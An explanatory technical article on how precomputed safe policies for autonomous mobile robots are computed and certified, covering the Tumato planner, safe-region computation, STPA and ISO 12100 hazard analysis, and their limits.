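# Precomputed safe policies for autonomous mobile robots: how their safety is computed, argued and certified

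## What is a precomputed safe policy, and what does it promise?

A precomputed safe policy is a set of instructions that engineers compute before a robot starts work. It gives an action for every situation they foresaw, and they choose those actions so that no foreseen outcome leads to harm. While the robot runs, its computer only has to identify the current situation and look up the corresponding action. Researchers in automated planning (the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions ahead of time) and control theory (the mathematics of steering physical systems) build such policies, often under different names, for machines such as warehouse vehicles, field robots and drones.

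A fixed table is attractive because engineers can prove properties of it before anyone has to stand next to the robot. The proof is always about a model of the robot, though, so what goes into the model matters a good deal.

### A factory vehicle with thirty-two states

In *Safe and Robust Robot Behavior Planning via Constraint Programming*, Vermaelen and Holvoet (2023) studied a battery-powered vehicle in an automated demonstration factory. The vehicle drives on three omnidirectional wheels, has a short conveyor belt on top, and docks at workstations to load and unload small workpieces. It shares the floor with people, with no barrier between them.

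A *state* describes the robot and its surroundings at one moment, in as much detail as the model allows. Here it consists of four variables: location (corridor, charger, workstation 1 or workstation 2), battery (low or ok), load (loaded or free) and belt (on or off), giving 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 states. It does not include the vehicle's exact position or the people. A separate software module turns the sensor readings into these coarse values.

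An *action* has preconditions and one or more outcomes. Driving to workstation 1 is possible only from the corridor. The intended outcome is arrival; the alternative is that something blocks the workstation and the vehicle is still in the corridor. Taking on a workpiece has three outcomes: the piece arrives, or it gets stuck while the belt keeps running, or it jams the belt altogether. Stopping the belt has just one, which means that in the model it never fails. (That is a heavier assumption than it looks, since stopping the belt is the remedy for the main hazard in the example.)

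The hazard is a belt that runs while the vehicle is in the corridor or at the charger, where it could drop workpieces near people. Any state that fits this description is an *unsafe state*, and 8 of the 32 do. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state. Vermaelen and Holvoet computed theirs with Tumato, a planner that translates a description of states, actions and safety rules into constraints and solves them. Four of its entries look like this:

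| Location | Battery | Load | Belt | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | ok | free | off | drive to workstation 1 |
| corridor | low | free | off | drive to charger |
| workstation 2 | ok | free | on | stop belt |
| corridor | low | free | on | stop belt |

The safety rule changes the behaviour in the third row. Without the rule, the planner would send the vehicle towards workstation 1 with the belt still running, because the vehicle will need the belt there anyway. The policy also doesn't stop the belt while the vehicle is driving, since the vehicle might reach the corridor before the belt stops. The last row covers a state that is already unsafe. The vehicle should never get there through its own actions, but something outside the model might put it there.

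### When an action fails

Suppose the vehicle sets off for workstation 1, finds it blocked, and is still in the corridor.

A controller with a fixed plan holds a list of steps, such as driving to workstation 1, taking on a workpiece and stopping the belt. If it runs through the steps without checking their preconditions, the next step starts the belt in the corridor, which is the unsafe state. If it checks the preconditions, the vehicle halts and someone has to come and fix the problem.

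*Replanning* means computing a new plan during operation when something unexpected happens. The best-known simple version is FF-Replan, which won the 2004 probabilistic planning competition. It ignores the probabilities, plans as if each action had a single certain outcome, follows the plan until it reaches an unexpected state, and plans again from there (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007). This is adequate for the blocked workstation, because the belt is off, nothing is lost, and the new plan is the same as the old one. Yoon and colleagues found the method strong on problems of this sort, where a failure does no lasting damage. They also acknowledged that it has no explicit means of avoiding actions with a real chance of leading to a state from which the goal can't be reached.

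In *Climber*, a test problem by Thiébaux and Little for the 2008 competition, a person is stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. The person can call for help, and someone will certainly put the ladder back, or can climb down without it and risk death. The chance of death is 0.5 in their written description and 0.4 in their code. The risky plan takes one action and the safe plan takes two, so a planner that assumes the good outcome and searches for the shortest plan will choose the risky one. Replanning cannot help if the person dies.

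When the workstation is blocked, a vehicle with a complete precomputed policy looks up its current state, which is again the state in the first row, and tries again. To an onlooker, this looks the same as replanning. The two approaches differ on the roof, because computing a safe policy requires considering both outcomes of the climb, and one of them is enough to rule out the climb.

With a replanner, a robot can reach a state on the factory floor before anyone learns that no acceptable plan exists from there. Tumato reports such a state to the engineer beforehand and produces no policy until the engineer has changed the specification (Vermaelen, 2023, *Safe Behavior Specification and Planning for Autonomous Robotic Systems in Uncertain Environments*).

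How much this matters depends on how many actions are irreversible. In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) simulated a rover that repairs power equipment on the Moon, where pulling a module out of a live unit permanently ruins the connector. Replanning on unchecked assumptions, as FF-Replan does, led to a hazardous action in 7% of trials. Their own method also replans, but it measures every precondition before an irreversible action, and it carried out no hazardous actions in 21,000 trials with sound observations. So the hazardous actions came from acting before checking, which a replanner can avoid.

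In the same experiments, procedures of the kind that space agencies validate before launch completed none of the runs with unforeseen faults, while the new method completed 20 out of 21. When the procedures had no branch for a situation, the system stopped and waited for instructions from Earth. A precomputed policy has the same limitation, even if it covers far more situations than a hand-written procedure.

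### Kinds of uncertainty

"No foreseen outcome leads to harm" can mean several things, depending on how the engineers describe what they do not know.

The factory example lists the possible outcomes without probabilities. Planners call such outcomes *non-deterministic*. Vermaelen and Holvoet chose this approach because stuck workpieces and missed dockings happen too sporadically to estimate their probabilities well. Without probabilities, a safe policy has to be safe under every listed outcome, however unlikely. Listing too many outcomes may leave no safe action, and the guarantee does not cover any outcome the engineers leave out.

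Where good probability estimates do exist, Vermaelen and Holvoet themselves recommend a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a model in which each action leads to the possible next states with known probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The usual aim is to find the policy with the highest probability of reaching a target while avoiding bad states, and that probability may well be below 1. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, warn that the best policy is often highly sensitive to small errors in the probabilities. One remedy is to give each probability as a range. For example, if an action leads to state A with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8, and otherwise to state B with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4, then the probability of A must be at least 0.6, because the probability of B is at most 0.4.

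Badings and colleagues also distinguish chance from lack of knowledge. Small differences in how a car accelerates each time are due to chance. If the car's mass is known only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kg, however, that mass is fixed and could be found by weighing the car, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a random value that changes on every trip.

Motion calls for a third description, because speeds and positions vary continuously and nobody can list all the outcomes. Narendra, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *CSymPlan*, whose robot is an arm bolted in place, use *bounded disturbances*. They write the motion as

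$$\dot{\xi} \in f(\xi,u) \oplus [-w,w],$$

where $\xi$ is the state (position and velocity), $u$ the command, and $w$ the largest error they allow for. At each moment the true rate of change may be anything within $w$ of the predicted one. A second bound, $z$, limits the difference between the measured state and the true one. This is the factory list again with a continuous range in place of separate items, and the policy has to be safe across the whole range. The bounds themselves come from errors recorded during representative motions, with a margin on top, so an error larger than any on record remains possible.

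A robot may also be uncertain about its current state because its sensors do not reveal all of it. This is called *partial observability*. If the factory vehicle's sensors did not show whether its belt was running, it could not distinguish "corridor, belt on" from "corridor, belt off", and a table indexed by observations would need one action that is safe in both. The lunar rover has this problem constantly. Its inventory record may list a spare part that turns out to be broken, so its software marks each fact as true, false or undecided and never treats the record alone as evidence. The factory policy has no "undecided" value. If the software module reports the wrong state, the vehicle takes the action that is correct for the reported state rather than for its actual one.

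### Safety and task completion

Leslie Lamport introduced the terms *safety* and *liveness* for computer programs in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977). A safety property requires that something bad, such as a collision, never happens. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. For a robot, this means completing its task, such as unloading what it carries. A vehicle that stays at its charger forever with its belt off is safe but does not satisfy this liveness property.

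Safety and progress rest on different assumptions. *LTL Semantics for Tumato* (Vermaelen and Holvoet, 2025) requires safety to hold for every listed outcome, but bases progress towards the goal on the intended outcome only. Proving that the goods eventually arrive therefore requires a *fairness* assumption, which states that an action the vehicle repeats often enough will eventually have its intended effect. The proof is by contradiction. Every entry in the policy has an intended outcome that brings the vehicle closer to its goal. If the vehicle circles for ever without arriving, then from some state the intended outcome never occurs, however often the vehicle tries, and fairness rules that out.

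In *Iterative Depth-First Search for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning* (2022), a *strong* policy reaches the goal without ever passing through the same state twice, while a *strong cyclic* policy may loop as long as a path to the goal always remains. The factory policy is strong cyclic. Someone who keeps parking a trolley in front of workstation 1 can prevent deliveries indefinitely, but this cannot make the belt run in the corridor, because safety does not depend on fairness.

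Some guarantees mix the two. Narendra and colleagues prove a *reach-avoid* property, which means that the robot reaches the goal within a set time and stays safe until it gets there. This property does not cover what happens after arrival, when a delivery vehicle is still among people. Covering that period requires *invariance*, which means that the robot stays safe for all time.

### The form of the guarantee

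A policy is *sound* if it never prescribes an action that breaks a safety rule, and *complete* if it has an entry for every state in the model. Completeness means something different for a planner. *PRP Rebooted* (2023) proves that its planner is complete in the sense that it will eventually find a strong cyclic policy if one exists. Many planners produce only a *closed* policy, which has entries just for the states that the robot can reach from its starting point by following the policy. A closed policy is enough as long as the model is right, but the additional entries of a complete policy become useful when somebody pushes the robot into a state that it should not have been able to reach.

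Avoiding unsafe states takes some foresight, because an action that breaks no rule now may lead to a state from which disaster is unavoidable. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. For example, a vehicle moving at 2 m/s that can brake at 1 m/s² needs 2 metres to stop. If a person is standing 1.5 metres ahead and the vehicle cannot swerve, no action will prevent a collision, even though none has happened yet.

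The states to stay in are therefore fewer than the states that are not unsafe. Write $\mathrm{Succ}(s,a)$ for the set of states to which action $a$ may lead from state $s$. The *safe region* $W$ is the largest set that contains no unsafe state and in which every state $s$ has some action $a$ with $\mathrm{Succ}(s,a) \subseteq W$. (Other names for it are the winning region, the viability kernel and the maximal controlled invariant set.) The guarantee then has this form:

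*If the robot starts in $W$, follows a policy that always picks such an action, and each action really does lead to one of the states in $\mathrm{Succ}(s,a)$, then the robot never enters an unsafe state.*

The robot is in $W$ now, and every possible next state from a state in $W$ is also in $W$, so by induction the robot stays in $W$ for as long as it runs. In the factory example, $W$ consists of all 24 states that are not unsafe, because each has an action whose outcomes all obey the belt rule.

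The mathematics is thus the easy part, and the guarantee depends almost entirely on the third condition. Narendra and colleagues list what this condition requires for their arm. The computed set of next states must include every state that their equations of motion allow, the error in carrying out a command must stay within $w$, and the map of obstacles must match the room. The safety margin must also cover the hand and its tool, because the proof treats the hand as a point. If any obstacle or goal changes, the certificate no longer applies and they have to recompute the policy. They ran the precomputed version on a real arm, five times in each of five fixed scenes, and had no safety violations. They present this as evidence that their bounds were wide enough in that setup, and 25 runs can support little more than that.

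Vermaelen and Holvoet also acknowledge that the policy cannot prevent an outside force from pushing the vehicle straight into an unsafe state. The policy does contain an action that restores safety in one step, and if some state has no such action, the planner reports this before the vehicle is switched on. The safety case for a particular machine in a particular building must address whether the conditions hold there. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the machine is acceptably safe in that setting.

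Two other approaches leave some of the checking until the robot is running. A *runtime monitor* checks whether a stated condition still holds and reports when it does not. A *shield*, or safety filter, blocks or replaces any proposed action that could lead out of the safe region, so that a component with no safety guarantee of its own can pursue the task.

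## Which hazards can such a policy address, and which can it not?

If engineers forget to mark a dangerous state as unsafe, a precomputed policy may lead the robot into it, even though every proof about the policy is correct. In the factory example, Vermaelen and Holvoet wrote the belt rule from their own knowledge of the vehicle. For a commercial machine, such rules should come from a hazard analysis, which engineers start before any planning.

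### Risk assessment under ISO 12100

ISO 12100 is the general international standard for designing safe machinery. Its first edition dates from 2010. The definitions below follow a draft of the second edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), and may still change. In a notice titled *Safety of machinery* (2026), the German standards body DIN invited comments on a newer draft until 14 September 2026.

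The designer sets the machine's limits, such as its uses and the space it works in, then lists the hazards, estimates the risk from each, and decides whether to reduce it. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm to people, and *risk* combines the probability of that harm with its severity. To reduce a risk, the designer first tries to change the machine itself, then adds guards or protective devices, and warns users about whatever risk remains. Changing how the machine operates counts as changing the machine, so a rule that keeps the belt off in the corridor probably belongs to the first of these steps. A laser scanner that stops the vehicle when someone comes near is a protective device.

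Belzile, Wanang-Siyapdjie and colleagues, in *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment*, made this kind of assessment for a small rover on a building site in Montreal. They first surveyed the workers, held interviews and visited the site. They then rated each hazard on four scales (severity, frequency of exposure, probability, and whether people can avoid the harm) and used a flow chart to turn the ratings into an index from 1 to 6. Of the 14 hazards, three score 6: a vehicle or worker crushing the robot, an unexpected component failure, and obstacles on the ground. Collision scores 5. With countermeasures, every index drops to 1 or 2.

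Only about four of those countermeasures concern the robot's behaviour: keeping a distance from workers, charging in time, driving more slowly and braking automatically. The others include a level floor, a light metal cage, marked lanes and regular maintenance, and no policy can supply any of them.

The indices are judgements. Belzile and colleagues give a low battery and equipment left on the ground the same ratings on all four scales, but assign the first an index of 5 and the second an index of 2. The lower indices after countermeasures are also estimates. *A System-Dynamic Model for Human–Robot Interaction* (Steijn, Van Gulijk and colleagues, 2023) describes the effect of cooperative robots on workplace safety as "not yet fully understood", which makes such risks harder to estimate in general.

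### STPA, step by step

A planner cannot directly use ISO's definition of a hazard as a potential source of harm. A moving vehicle fits that definition, but if engineers marked every state in which it moves as unsafe, the vehicle could never move. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) defines hazards in a way that is much closer to a planner's unsafe states.

In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) treat safety as a matter of control and argue that accidents can happen without any part failing first. In one of their examples, the brake pedals in a flight simulator kept breaking, although those in the real aircraft did not. The simulator didn't reproduce the slight dip of the nose when an aircraft comes to a stop, so pilots braked longer and harder than necessary. The best remedy was to correct the software.

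The method has four steps, which a warehouse robot can illustrate. Gianpiero Negri, who heads a robotics safety centre at Amazon Robotics, presented an analysis of one at an MIT workshop in March 2026, *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026). The robot carries goods at up to 2 m/s, day and night, in aisles it shares with people.

**Losses and hazards.** A loss is anything the system's stakeholders find unacceptable. Negri lists an injured or dead worker, damage to the warehouse, and downtime. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. "Aircraft in flight" is not a hazard, because an aircraft has to fly. Brake failure is a possible cause of a hazard rather than a hazard itself, and Leveson and Thomas warn that naming components this early in the analysis makes it easy to overlook other causes. Negri's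 hazards are the robot touching or coming very close to a worker, driving at speed near people, and being in a restricted zone or unable to move.

Engineers then restate each hazard as a constraint that rules it out. Negri turns the hazard of speed near people into a limit of 1.0 m/s within 2 metres of a person and 0.5 m/s within 1 metre.

The **control structure** is a diagram of which parts of the system command which others, and what feedback comes back. It includes people as well as software. Each controller has a *process model*, its internal record of the situation, and many accidents start when that record is wrong. Negri's diagram of the existing design already showed two weaknesses. The human operator received only periodic logs, and the robot's safety logic had just two settings, normal operation and emergency stop.

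**Unsafe control actions.** For each command, analysts ask when it would be dangerous

- not to give it,
- to give it at all,
- to give it too early, too late or in the wrong order,
- to stop it too soon or continue it too long.

Negri lists nine unsafe control actions. In one, the robot gets no stop command although someone is within its braking distance. In another, it starts moving again while a person is still 0.8 metres away. In a third, it stays stopped too long because the software has misclassified a harmless object, which causes downtime but hurts nobody.

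Finally, analysts work out scenarios in which each unsafe action could occur, or in which a correct command could fail to take effect. In one of Negri's scenarios, 50 robots run on a system designed for 20, which raises the delay in the control loop from 22 to 180 milliseconds. Although nothing has broken, a robot moving at 2 m/s travels 36 centimetres during the longer delay before it begins to brake.

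The last step of STPA, building scenarios, is the least structured. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a fixed format for scenarios, partly to help newcomers who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps. The paper on *FASR*, a tool that finds unsafe control actions automatically, describes most STPA work as manual, slow and prone to error.

Published applications of STPA to mobile robots differ widely in scope. Pissoort, Vanoost and colleagues (2023), in *Case Study Analysis of STPA on an Industrial Cooperative Robot*, also covered an autonomous mobile robot. Real-world examples were hard to find at the time, so they drew up a list of losses and hazards for autonomous mobile systems that other analysts could start from. They also found differences between analysing a new system and an existing one, and stressed the choice of vocabulary, which matters because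 "hazard" has different meanings in ISO 12100 and STPA. Adriaensen, Costantino and colleagues (2021) studied a heavy-load arm on a mobile base but analysed only a single controller for its operating modes. Berger, Buysse and colleagues, in *Applying STPA on Mixed Fleet Factory Scenarios*, analysed whole fleets in three factory scenarios.

### From a finding to a condition on states

Vermaelen and Holvoet describe a second robot, which picks up objects at one location and delivers them to another through a corridor. It has to secure each object before the journey. They do not use STPA, but the hazard fits its pattern:

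| STPA result | For this robot |
|---|---|
| Loss | a falling object injures someone |
| Hazard | the robot is in the corridor with an unsecured object on board |
| Constraint | a robot with an unsecured object must stay out of the corridor |
| Unsafe control action | the robot sets off for the drop-off point before it has secured the object |

Three true-or-false variables are enough to express the constraint: *obj* (an object is on board), *sec* (the object is secure) and *c* (the robot is in the corridor). The condition is

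$$(\mathit{obj} \land \neg \mathit{sec}) \rightarrow \neg c,$$

or in words, if there is an object and it is not secure, the robot is not in the corridor. With three locations and two battery levels, the variables allow 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations, and the condition rules out two of them.

A condition on states forbids the robot from being in the corridor with a loose object, however it got there. The planner then has to rule out every action that could lead to that state, and nobody has to list those actions by hand. Vermaelen and Holvoet show the problem with a rule about actions that requires the robot to be securing an object, or to have secured it, from the moment it is on board until its delivery. This rule does not forbid driving while the robot is still securing the object, so it works only if securing takes no time.

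Software can do part of this translation. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (Petzold and von Hanxleden, 2024) gives rules that turn STPA results into formulas of linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what holds next, always or eventually. It then generates a model of the system's behaviour from these formulas. To do so, Petzold and von Hanxleden had to add a list of *desired* control actions to STPA, because the list of unsafe control actions covers only what a system must not do, and a machine that does nothing would satisfy much of it.

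### Hazards that a policy can treat

Precomputed policies are best suited to hazards from the robot's loads and tools. These hazards arise when two conditions combine, such as a loose object in the corridor or a running belt near people, and the robot controls both conditions. A few variables with a few values each describe the whole situation. The same would apply to a mowing blade that may turn only inside a fenced field.

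Falls are also fairly simple to address, because stairs and ledges do not move. Engineers need to mark the places next to them as unsafe only once. The same is true of walls and racks, as long as the map is right.

Collisions with people are harder to address. Negri's speed limits are already conditions on states, since they depend only on the robot's speed and its distance from the nearest person, but a person's movement can put the robot over the limit. If someone steps out from behind a shelf 1.5 metres in front of a robot moving at 2 m/s, the robot is immediately at twice the permitted speed. A policy can prevent this only if the model includes the places where people might appear, and the robot then has to slow down before every blind corner. The factory model leaves people out, so some other component has to keep the vehicle from hitting them.

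Running out of power can be a safety problem or a nuisance, depending on the machine. Vermaelen and Holvoet make recharging a goal that takes priority over transport, but none of their safety rules covers the battery. The policy sends the vehicle to the charger once the software reports a low battery. Driving uses no charge in their model, however, so the proof does not show that the vehicle will get there. The engineers have to set the low-battery threshold high enough for the trip. If they set it too low, a ground vehicle will usually just stop. A drone would fall, so its model needs to include the remaining charge in the state and count any state with too little charge to reach a landing place as unsafe.

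The main risk from a blocked route is that the robot won't finish its task. The policy can prescribe another attempt, or another route if the model contains one. Vermaelen and Holvoet add that if an action could keep failing forever, the engineers should change either the model or the robot. Negri nevertheless classes a robot that cannot move as a hazard, because downtime is one of the losses in the analysis. A robot that stops for every doubtful object is safer for people but stands still more often, so reducing one hazard can increase the other.

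STPA allows analysts to rank losses, so that an injury outweighs a delay. Tumato, the planner by Vermaelen and Holvoet, does not rank its safety rules. If an engineer entered "never stand still" as a safety rule, it would have the same force as "never hit anyone", and if the two conflicted in some state, there would be no policy. Vermaelen and Holvoet suggest weighting the rules by severity as future work. Until the rules can be weighted, it makes sense to enter hazards to people as safety rules and hazards to the task as goals.

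### Hazards that a policy cannot cover by itself

If the sensors miss a person, the robot takes an action that would be safe in an empty aisle. Negri describes several hypothetical ways this could happen. Another robot drives past and blocks part of the laser scanner's view for 67 milliseconds, about two scans, and someone steps into the blocked area. Workers wear yellow vests, which the training data did not cover. The lighting changes over three months, and the perception software's accuracy falls from 98.2% to 91.7% without triggering an alarm. Even Negri's target for the finished system, to detect at least 98% of hazards across 50,000 test scenarios, would permit 1,000 misses. On a manually driven machine, the driver might notice what a sensor misses. In *Safety risk sources of autonomous mobile machines*, Malm, Tiusanen and colleagues therefore count problems with such sensors among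 the risks that exist only in autonomous machines.

Negri addresses this with a *runtime safety supervisor*, a layer between the human operator and the navigation software. One component checks for unfamiliar inputs, gradual drift, delays and failing sensors. Another predicts risks a short way ahead, and a third chooses a response, which may be a lower speed, a different operating mode or an emergency stop. For example, when the inputs look unfamiliar, the robot must slow to 0.5 m/s within two seconds. A robot moving at 2 m/s could travel almost 4 metres in that time, so the rule helps when sensors are becoming unreliable but does little to protect a person already in its path.

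The supervisor is a proposal. Negri's status slide lists its analysis, design and simulation as still in progress, and Amazon had not yet scheduled a 30-day pilot with 10 robots or a six-month trial with 120. One of the closing slides lists all eight safety requirements as "satisfied", which can only mean that the design assigns a component to each requirement.

Brake failure violates a different assumption of the proof, that the command to stop has one of the outcomes listed in the model. Engineers have to leave this failure out of the model and make it unlikely by other means, such as a second brake and maintenance. If they added "the brakes fail" as a possible outcome of every braking action, hardly any state in which the robot moves would be safe, and the planner would find no policy that drives anywhere. A sensor that reports its own failure is easier to deal with, because the failure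 can be a variable in the state, and the policy can prescribe slow driving or a standstill whenever it is true. This does not help with a scanner whose signal weakens gradually without an alarm, which is another of Negri's scenarios.

A robot on a building site is exposed to many outside forces. Belzile and colleagues include among them objects that fall on the robot and vehicles that crush it, and their remedies are a metal cage and marked lanes. The policy's entries for recovering from a push help only if the robot still works afterwards.

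The model can include some misuse. ISO requires designers to consider *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which is use that the designer did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. One example is putting too heavy a workpiece on the factory vehicle. Vermaelen and Holvoet's model covers the result, because it lists a jammed belt as one outcome of loading, but it has no variable for a person who climbs onto the vehicle for a ride. Belzile and colleagues also list loading an incorrect program, and that program may be the policy itself.

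An attacker can deliberately alter the table or feed the robot false sensor values. The draft of ISO 12100 adds a clause on cybersecurity and protection against corruption. A proof about the original table does not apply to an altered one, and even a correct table does not protect against false sensor values. Because the table is fixed, however, software can compare it with a trusted copy each time the robot starts.

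Negri argues that classical safety standards, including ISO 12100, are poorly suited to identifying hazards that nobody listed. According to Negri, the standards are based on the assumptions that designers fully specify a machine's behaviour at design time, can enumerate its faults, and validate it once. Negri holds that none of these assumptions is true of robots that use machine learning and operate in fleets of more than a million.

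This is a little unfair to ISO 12100. The draft counts dangers present throughout normal use as hazards, even when nothing is faulty, and designers must now consider the evolving behaviour of artificial intelligence when identifying hazards. The first assumption is also true of a precomputed policy, because the table does not change while the robot runs. Negri's argument applies fully to the perception software that supplies the state, so a team could specify every decision in advance and still not know how the robot will behave when the yellow vests appear.

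STPA does not guarantee that every hazard is identified either. Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe control action provably complete, but that claim covers only the ways a known command can lead to a known hazard. They offer criteria and examples for identifying the hazards themselves, and they expect later steps to uncover some that the first step missed. Engineers can then add the new condition to the specification and recompute the policy. If the hazard involves something that the state does not describe, such as a passenger on the vehicle, they first need a new variable and a sensor to measure it.

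## How can a policy be safe whatever an action's outcome?

When engineers add a condition and recompute the policy, they must find the safe region again, because a state that used to be harmless may now lead somewhere unsafe. For a model with finitely many states, a short procedure finds the region exactly. It assumes an opponent picks each action's outcome from the list, so the result does not depend on how likely any outcome is.

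### Finding the safe region by deletion

The procedure starts with all states that are not unsafe. For each of them, it checks whether at least one action has all its outcomes inside the set, and it deletes the states that have no such action. Some of the remaining states may have relied on a state that is now gone, so it checks them all again, and it stops when a pass deletes nothing. If $S$ is the set of all states and $U$ the set of unsafe ones, then

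$$W_0 = S \setminus U, \qquad W_{k+1} = \{\, s \in W_k : \mathrm{Succ}(s,a) \subseteq W_k \text{ for some action } a \,\},$$

where $\mathrm{Succ}(s,a)$ is again the set of states to which action $a$ may lead from $s$. There are only finitely many states to delete, so the procedure must stop, and the set it stops with is the safe region $W$. In each state of $W$, the policy can use any action that passed the final check.

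The intermediate set $W_k$ contains exactly the states from which some policy can keep the robot out of unsafe states for its next $k$ actions, whatever the outcomes. This is true by definition for $k = 0$. Suppose it is true for some $k$. A policy can keep the robot safe for $k+1$ actions exactly when the robot is not in an unsafe state now and has an action that is certain to take it to a state in $W_k$. The next pass keeps exactly those states, so the claim is true for $k+1$ and, by induction, for every $k$. Once a pass deletes nothing, all later sets are the same, so the remaining states are safe for any number of actions.

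The same argument shows that the procedure never deletes a state unnecessarily. If it deletes a state in pass $k+1$, no policy of any kind can guarantee $k+1$ safe actions from there.

### A grid with drifting moves

Vermaelen and Holvoet illustrate safety rules with a 5×5 grid whose 16 outer cells are unsafe, perhaps because they lie next to stairs or a wall. The robot can move up, down, left or right. Each move takes it one cell ahead or, if it drifts, to one of the two cells diagonally ahead. A move to the right therefore always ends one column further right, but may end one row higher or lower.

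The paper does not apply the deletion procedure to this grid, but the grid is small enough to work through by hand. The procedure starts with the 9 inner cells.

The first pass deletes the four inner corners. A robot in an inner corner has unsafe cells on two sides, and any move away from one side runs along the other and may drift into it. This leaves the centre and the middle cell of each inner side. The second pass deletes the centre, since every move from there may now end in a deleted corner. Each of the remaining four cells had only one safe move, towards the centre, so the third pass deletes them too, and the safe region is empty.

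The number of moves that some policy can guarantee from each inner cell follows from the pass that deleted it:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Middle** | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A robot that seldom drifts might survive much longer than two moves. Engineers would need probabilities to say how much longer, and this model doesn't include them.

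If the robot also has a "stay" action that never fails, the first pass deletes nothing, and the safe region grows from empty to all 9 inner cells. A wheeled robot with good brakes on a level floor more or less has this action, but a drone in gusty wind may not.

Staying put is safe, but a delivery robot also has to arrive, and safe actions can't always guarantee that. Suppose the robot has to travel from the left-middle inner cell to the right-middle one, two cells away. Its only safe move is to the right, which takes it to the centre or to the cell directly above or below the centre. From either of those two, it can safely move back into the middle row, and if it drifts the right way, it reaches its destination. Every move from the centre is also safe, because none can reach an outer cell, but any of them can end in an inner corner, where the only safe action is to stay. The robot can therefore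 wait in the centre for ever or move and risk getting stuck in a corner. Since neither choice guarantees arrival, the engineers would have to change the robot or the building, for instance by adding a slower move that does not drift.

### How Tumato builds a policy

Tumato, the planner behind the factory policy, comes from KU Leuven in Belgium. Tung Dinh, Cruz Torres and Holvoet (2018) presented the original version, for drones, in *Sound and complete reactive UAV behavior using constraint programming*. In that version, every action had exactly one effect. Vermaelen and Holvoet added the alternative outcomes, a new kind of safety rule, and a way to choose among remedies when the robot is already in an unsafe state.

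In a Tumato specification, each action has preconditions, an intended effect, any alternative effects, a duration and a list of the resources it uses. Taking on a workpiece, for example, uses the belt and the motors, because the motors hold the vehicle in place during the transfer. Two actions that need the same resource cannot run at once. Goals can depend on conditions and are ordered by priority. For example, the vehicle should charge its battery if the battery is low, otherwise unload if it is loaded, and otherwise load.

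Safety rules come in two kinds. A *reaction rule* forces or forbids a particular action when the current state meets some condition, such as "if the belt is running in the corridor, stop the belt". A *state rule* is a condition that every outcome of the next action has to satisfy:

$$\text{allowed}(a,s) \iff \text{every } s' \in \mathrm{Succ}(s,a) \text{ satisfies all state rules.}$$

As with the loose object in the corridor, a state rule saves engineers from listing the dangerous actions by hand. For the belt hazard, one state rule replaces at least three reaction rules. Vermaelen and Holvoet add the comment "And probably more rules" at the end of their list of these reaction rules.

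Tumato then sets up a separate *constraint satisfaction problem* for every state. Such a problem consists of unknowns and the conditions their values must jointly meet, and Choco, an open-source general-purpose solver, searches for values that meet them. The unknowns are the actions at each step of a plan and the states in between. The conditions are the preconditions, effects, resources, safety rules and the goal. The state rules apply to every possible next state at each step, and the plan relies on actions having their intended effects only to make progress towards the goal.

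Once the solver has found a plan, Tumato keeps the first step as the entry for that state and discards the rest. In the factory example, plans may have up to five steps, but none needs more than four. For instance, when the vehicle is empty at workstation 2 and the belt is running, the plan is to stop the belt, drive to the corridor, drive to workstation 1 and take on a workpiece.

Plans for different states can conflict, since the plan for one state might lead to another state whose plan leads straight back. Tumato therefore adds constraints as it plans to prevent conflicts, and in the factory example the number of constraints grows from 518 to 5,266.

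An entry can contain several actions, and the planner cannot predict which will take effect first. It therefore requires every outcome of each action to be safe on its own, so the vehicle stops its belt before driving off rather than while driving.

**Restoring safety.** The planner also needs an entry for states that are already unsafe. The same check applies, so every outcome of the next action must be safe. Among the actions that pass, the planner picks the quickest. If the vehicle is in the corridor with its belt running, stopping the belt has a duration of 1. Vermaelen and Holvoet name driving to the charger as the slower alternative, but this looks like a slip, since the belt would still be running on arrival and their own specification forbids that at the charger. Driving to workstation 2, where the belt may run, does pass the check, but it has a duration of 10 and the hazard would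 last the whole drive.

The remedy has to work in a single step, and Vermaelen leaves longer remedies to future research. This hardly matters for the belt, but a robot that someone has pushed two cells deep into a forbidden area may need two moves to get out. Tumato would reject that model even though the remedy is obvious.

**Size and speed.** Computing a policy for the factory model, with 32 states and 8 actions, takes 2 to 3 seconds on a dual-core 1.6 GHz processor. A larger model with 2,688 states and 18 actions takes about 75 seconds. The time grew roughly 30-fold for 84 times as many states, which is encouraging, but two models are weak evidence of a trend. The number of variables is the bigger worry, because each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of states. At the larger model's time per state, ten more such variables would increase the time from 75 seconds to about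 21 hours, and twenty would increase it to two and a half years. Vermaelen and Holvoet also found that the search for the best remedy slows the planner down as plans get longer or more states are unsafe. All of this happens before the robot starts work, so a slow computation delays only the engineers.

### When checking one step ahead is enough

Tumato never runs the deletion procedure. It checks only one action ahead, which corresponds to the first pass. In the grid, that pass lets the robot move from the centre into a corner where it has no safe move left.

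Completeness closes this gap. Suppose that every state that obeys the rules has an entry, and that every outcome of every entry obeys the rules. Then the robot can stay in the set of all states that obey the rules for ever, so the first pass of the deletion procedure would delete nothing, and the induction holds. If even one of these states has no entry, the robot may arrive there and the argument fails. The proof of safety therefore depends on completeness, which is also convenient when someone has pushed the robot off course.

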